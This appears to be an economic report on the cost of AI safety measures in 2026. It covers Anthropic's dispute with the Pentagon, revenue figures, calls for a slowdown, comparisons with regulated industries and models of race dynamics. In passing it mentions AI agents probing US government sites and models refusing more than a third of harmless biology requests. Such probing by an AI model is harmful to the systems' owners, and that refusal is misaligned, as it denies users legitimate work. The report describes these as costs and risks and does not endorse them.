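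In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the term, and the company refused a day before the deadline. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the February and March dates from the court's opinion.

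Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal judge in California found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

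The lost contract was small for Anthropic. Its full value equals 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.2 billion according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The true loss is probably larger, because defence contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work either. Still, a company that depended on military customers might not have been able to refuse.

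### Anthropic's growth

Despite the blacklisting, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026). In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. By December 4 its shares were trading 45% above the offer price.

| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
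|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |

The Anthropic figures come from its share filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI publishes no full accounts, so its figures come from press reports. Its growth and operating loss are from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and its revenue is from CFi.CN (2026), *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力*. According to CFi.CN, part of the revenue gap arises because the two companies account for sales through cloud providers differently.

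Landymore says Anthropic dominates the market for business customers but does not give its share. OpenAI says its own annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

Anthropic's caution may have won it customers, but its models were also popular with programmers, and businesses that build Claude into their daily work find it expensive to switch. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare two equally capable models that differed in safety, which nobody has done.

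Anthropic was also not clearly the more cautious company while it was growing. In June, it held back some of its Mythos model's hacking abilities, calling the release "deliberately more conservative". But in August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic's success may also have funded some of its safety work.

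The third quarter offers a rough comparison. OpenAI grew about as fast as Anthropic, even though the quarter included the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's first pause and most of its second. The two growth rates may not measure exactly the same thing, and a delay in training could take months to affect sales, but there is no sign that customers left as soon as OpenAI slowed down. Anthropic's record likewise suggests only that a developer can pay for today's safeguards, refuse a large customer's terms and still grow very quickly.

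### Cheaper models from China

Customers who care mainly about price can choose open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. The best of these are Chinese. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones, according to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but American officials describe the same trend. A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese models, according to The Record.

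Downloads are a poor measure of lost sales, because they leave out closed models such as Claude and include people who would never have paid for one. Companies also choose Chinese models because they work well and are easy to customise. Low prices matter too, but weaker safety probably does not explain them. Skipping classifiers that add 1% to computing costs would save a developer very little, and even a 20% saving would not explain a model that sold for a fraction of its rivals' price. Mills reports that some customers consider open-weight models safer.

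This does show that many customers will switch to save money, as Leike feared. If safety work someday made American models much more expensive, developers that skipped it would easily find customers.

### The September calls for a slower pace

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading developers must improve their models more slowly. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that day.

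They wanted to slow down together for the reason Anthropic had given in February. At a staff meeting, Altman had already discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui. But an agreement among American companies would not cover their Chinese competitors. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead, so he wanted the United States and other countries to try to bring China under similar limits. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

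David Sacks, a former White House AI official, suspected the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Chinese analysts interviewed by Global Times shared his suspicion. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, but smaller ones would struggle.

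The companies' behaviour gave critics some grounds for suspicion. News of Anthropic's plans for a giant share offering came out the day before Amodei's essay, and the company was signing enormous contracts for computing power. The Wall Street Journal noted that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. OpenAI did stop training eight days after the essay, as Sacks had demanded, but it was responding to a security failure and resumed within two weeks.

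Whatever the companies' motives, who benefits would depend on the rule. A limit on how quickly the most advanced models improve would bind the leaders first and give others time to catch up. A requirement for expensive paperwork would favour the leaders, as the fixed costs of drug and device approval do in those industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes something closer to the second. Developers would have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, working towards the structured safety arguments that aviation and nuclear power use.

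## What size of alignment tax do the other industries suggest?

A pause delays an AI company by weeks, monitoring uses some of its computing power, and a capital rule costs a bank a few hundredths of a percent on each loan. To compare them, this section uses share of revenue, months of delay, and the new entrants or business that a rule drives away. The conversions and the three AI cases that follow are this report's own estimates, not published findings.

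### Four industries in common units

Drug makers spent 17.7% of sales on research and development in 2019. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that trials before approval account for 60.5% of the cost of developing a drug, including spending on drugs that fail. Multiplying the two percentages puts the cost of these trials at 10.7% of sales. This is an upper bound on the safety cost, since companies would run many of the trials anyway. A cost of this size has not ruined the industry. Sertkaya and colleagues cite a study in which the operating profits of listed American drug makers rose from 15.3% of sales in 1979 to 23.4% in 2018.

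The best figures for medical devices come from relaxing a rule, so we have to work backwards to find the rule's effect. Submissions rose 315% after device types left the strictest class, which means the strict rule had held them 76% below the level they reached without it (1 − 1/4.15). The same calculation for patents gives 58%.

If the rules since the financial crisis raised banks' equity by five percentage points of assets, at a cost of 0.84 to 6 basis points per point, the total cost is 4 to 30 basis points. That is 0.7% to 5% of interest income if loans earn 6% interest. Compliance took 2.9% to 8.7% of community banks' non-interest expenses, or roughly 2% to 5% of revenue if those expenses are about 60% of revenue.

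Chemical makers' costs are already expressed as a share of turnover. Their lost business can be estimated from plant closures, which will remove 9% of European capacity. Companies blamed regulation for 8% of those closures. If the plants involved were of average size among those closing, regulation would account for the loss of about 0.7% of European capacity.

### Three cases for AI

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about 59% of its $17 billion revenue. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers used at most 27% to 38% of that computing. If they used a third, their share equaled about 20% of revenue, and the remaining computing, mostly for research, equaled about 39%.

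The low case resembles what Anthropic does now. Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing on safety in one week of 2026, and its classifiers add about 1% to the cost of serving customers. The middle case adds monitoring of all research and internal work, assuming the same 20% overhead as OpenAI's. The high case also applies that overhead to serving customers and spends a third of research computing on safety, the minimum share of research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and others called for in 2024.

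| Share of revenue | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 6% × 39% = 2.3% | 2.3% | 33% × 39% = 13.0% |
| Monitoring research and internal work | – | 20% × 39% = 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Checking customers' traffic | 1% × 20% = 0.2% | 0.2% | 20% × 20% = 4.0% |
| Total | 2.5% | 10.3% | 24.8% |

Staff and legal compliance would probably add less than a percentage point. The totals leave out sales that a developer loses by refusing harmless requests, which nobody has measured.

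The low case for delay is one month, slightly more than OpenAI's two pauses combined. The middle case is three months, like the notice period for a new chemical in the United States. The high case is a year, between the ten months that review adds for a moderately risky medical device and the FDA's 16 months for a drug.

| | Share of revenue | Delay | Entry or business lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | At most 11% | 16 months for FDA review, 86 with trials | At most 61% of new drugs after 1962 |
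| Medical devices | No estimate | 10 months for moderate risk | 58% of patents and 76% of submissions in the strictest class |
| Aviation | No good estimate | Several years, overlapping with design | No estimate |
| Banks | 0.7–5% for capital, 2–5% for compliance | None before each loan | A third of lost British lending moved to foreign branches |
| Chemicals | 2% | 3 months for a new US chemical | About 0.7% of European capacity |
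| **AI, low** | 2.5% | 1 month | Close to none |
| **AI, middle** | 10% | 3 months | Some small developers |
| **AI, high** | 25% | 12 months | 60–75% of new products, if approval worked as it did for devices |

The low and middle cases are within the range that drug makers, banks and chemical companies have paid while staying in business. But in those industries, a firm's competitors mostly had to pay too. In the two-firm example, a firm that paid the middle-case tax alone would lose about 30% of its profit but keep nearly all of its market share, because most of the money goes on research, which does not raise the cost of each additional sale. The high case would take around three-quarters of the firm's profit, which few firms would accept for long unless their rivals paid too.

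### Converting an overhead into time

The price of AI is falling so quickly that a cost disadvantage can be expressed as a time lag. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

Suppose a safety measure makes a system 20% more expensive to run. After t years the cost of the same performance is 1.2/13^t of what it would have been today without the measure. This equals 1 when

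t = ln(1.2)/ln(13) = 0.071 years, or 26 days.

If a company has a permanent 20% overhead, its prices stay 26 days behind those of a rival without the overhead for as long as prices fall at this rate. After 26 days, the company can match the rival's starting price, but by then the rival's costs have fallen too.

Other estimates of the price trend are lower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and warns that the decline may slow and may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found prices fell 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test, though 24.5-fold on another.

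| Extra running cost | Lag if prices fall 13-fold a year | 5-fold | 3.23-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 days | 2 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 22 days | 30 days |
| 20% | 26 days | 41 days | 57 days |
| 100% | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 900% (ten times the cost) | 11 months | 17 months | 24 months |

Christiano's guess that society could handle a 10% gap but not a tenfold one looks reasonable when the gap is measured in time, since 10% amounts to weeks and tenfold to a year or two. Leike's worry still applies to customers who compare prices today and see no reason to wait 26 days. But some customers pay far more than 20% extra for a feature they want. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a faster mode of the same model at twice the price.

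### Converting a delay into capability

The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A month's delay therefore amounts to about 1.2 points of progress, a three-month review to 3.5, and a year-long review to 14.

Leads at the top are much smaller than 14 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it in November 2026, five points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. At the trend rate, that lead is worth about four months. It may have been worth only about two, because the best score rose at about 28 points a year after Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, if the two Fable scores are comparable. They may not be, because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on November 4. By November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

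A long review could put one company behind its competitors. GPT-5 led the index with 150 points in August 2025. If OpenAI alone had held it back for a year, it would have faced Claude Fable 5, which scored more than 12 points higher, and at least eight Chinese models that also outscored it. Customers might also have been able to run a model about as good on their own computers, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

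A small lag is harder for users to notice. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four American companies were within 25 points of each other in March on a scale based on which of two answers people preferred. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which by the usual formula means people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time.

The index also measures only capability. A developer that releases a more reliable model a month late may lose nothing, and safeguards can allow an earlier release. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic says these safeguards are why it can offer Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

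Review delays add up when a company has to stop work on its next product during each review. A drug maker can develop its next medicine while the FDA reviews the last one, so a three-month review leaves it three months behind, however many products it launches. A rule that makes an AI developer stop training until the review ends, as OpenAI did in September, adds a new delay each time.

### What a late arrival loses in a race

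A year's delay would be ruinous for an AI developer if the first to reach very advanced AI took the whole market, but would do little harm if customers switched easily to whichever developer was best that month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a case between these. Three developers race from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. One wins a prize worth half the industry's final value, and the three share the rest equally. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

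Under the same formula, a developer that is a year behind two evenly matched rivals wins with probability 0.41/(0.41 + 1 + 1), or 17%, instead of the 33% it would have if all three were level.

| Delay borne by one developer | Chance of the prize | Expected value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | – |
| 1 month | 32% | −2% |
| 3 months | 29% | −7% |
| 12 months | 17% | −25% |

If all three arrive a year late, each still has a one-in-three chance, and the only commercial loss is a year's wait. These figures depend heavily on how much arriving early matters, which Gan did not measure. At the value of 0.075, it is worthwhile for racing developers to put half their computing power into capability research, the share Gan assumed. Halving that value reduces the loss from a year's delay to 14%, and doubling it raises the loss to 39%.

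Gan also compares the race with a common limit on research. The racing developers finish in 18 months, while the limit that maximizes their joint value extends development to 69 months. They race because each wants the prize and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If one developer adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Requiring every developer to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25% reduces the danger, but the developers offset some of that reduction by racing faster.

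The 69-month figure depends on assuming that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so it should not be read as a forecast. That 75% is a judgment taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25%, the difference in risk between racing and the common rule is 21 percentage points instead of 69 points. The model also fixes each developer's research share for the whole period and leaves out the revenue developers earn during it. I find the comparison between one firm's restraint and everyone's more useful than any of the dates, because it does not depend on the danger being exactly 75%.

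### Paying for safety without losing much time

Gan's paper on computing power uses the same scenario to ask where a developer should find more computing for safety. At full speed it puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up with the square root of the computing it uses. If x is the percentage that goes to capability research, the time to finish is

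12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)) months.

| Capability research | Months to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, full speed | 18.0 | – |
| 41.7%, after a 20% monitoring overhead | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| 36.7%, with a third of research going to safety | 19.8 | 1.8 |
| 25%, half the original share | 22.1 | 4.1 |

The first and last rows are Gan's, and the middle two apply the same formula. Even large transfers cause little delay, because research has diminishing returns and a slower developer does more of its work later, when it has more chips. Without growth in computing power, halving the research share would cause a delay of 7.5 months instead of 4.1.

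A developer can also take the computing from its customers, which reduces sales but takes no time from research. In Gan's main case, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and safety's share rises to nearly 15% if held constant. Moving more of the safety work to the start of the period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they will get more than about 63.5% of the computing once development is finished, because any delay in development then keeps a lot of computing from them. Otherwise, some should come from research too.

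This gives some support to the idea that money can replace delay, but the model assumes that safety research works. In it, half of the normal progress in safety happens without any dedicated computing, and the rest grows with the square root of the share of computing given to safety. It also has a single developer that obeys a regulator, so it leaves out the temptation to move computing back to capability research.

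### Business users and their suppliers

Many buyers of AI are companies that sell something else, and they have their own reasons to pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. A chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes gives bad advice, which damages the agency's reputation. The cost per unit of output is

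a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of useful safety training data, b/n^β is the cost of errors that more data could prevent, and a is what remains. If β is one half, four times as much data halves the preventable cost.

In Tsoy's model, each agency pays for its own accidents, so an agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can expand at its rivals' expense. This competition tends to push each agency's safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider's safety work benefits every agency, but the provider has to bargain for its fees and captures only part of the gain, so it may spend too little on safety. A minimum safety standard raises spending, though a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

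The result covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. Tsoy assumes a single provider that does not pay for accidents, although the results are similar in an extension where the provider is liable. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, which is false for a biologist whose model refuses more than a third of harmless sequences.

### Limits of the analogy

The other industries are a better guide to the alignment tax AI companies can afford than to the one they will choose to pay. The four most important differences between those industries and AI mainly affect delay.

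The reward for being first may be larger in AI, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, whereas a new heart drug does not help its maker invent the next ten medicines. In Gan's scenario, the final model makes research ten times as fast as the first. A small lead could then grow, though so far leads on Epoch AI's index have tended to disappear within months.

More of the harm from AI could fall on people who aren't customers, and who therefore can't punish a careless developer by switching to a competitor. Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect than drugs are, but American nuclear operators had less to gain from neglecting safety.

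AI also lacks a settled safety test. A drug trial ends on a planned date and measures an agreed outcome, but Anthropic's tests of dangerous abilities were often inconclusive. If a rule required proof of safety, the review might have no natural end and could run past the 12 months assumed in the high case.

Finally, foreign rivals are harder to regulate. A government could block sales of an unapproved AI model, as it does with drugs, but it could not easily stop a foreign company from training one or people from downloading it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to early August 2026, scored 157 in July. An American model first passed that score in March, a little over four months earlier. Given the margin of error on Kimi K3's score, the gap could be about three to seven months. Gan's paper on computing power allows a delay of 12 months, on the assumption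 that a rival needs about a year to catch up. On Epoch AI's figures, a year-long review that applied only to American companies would use up their whole lead.
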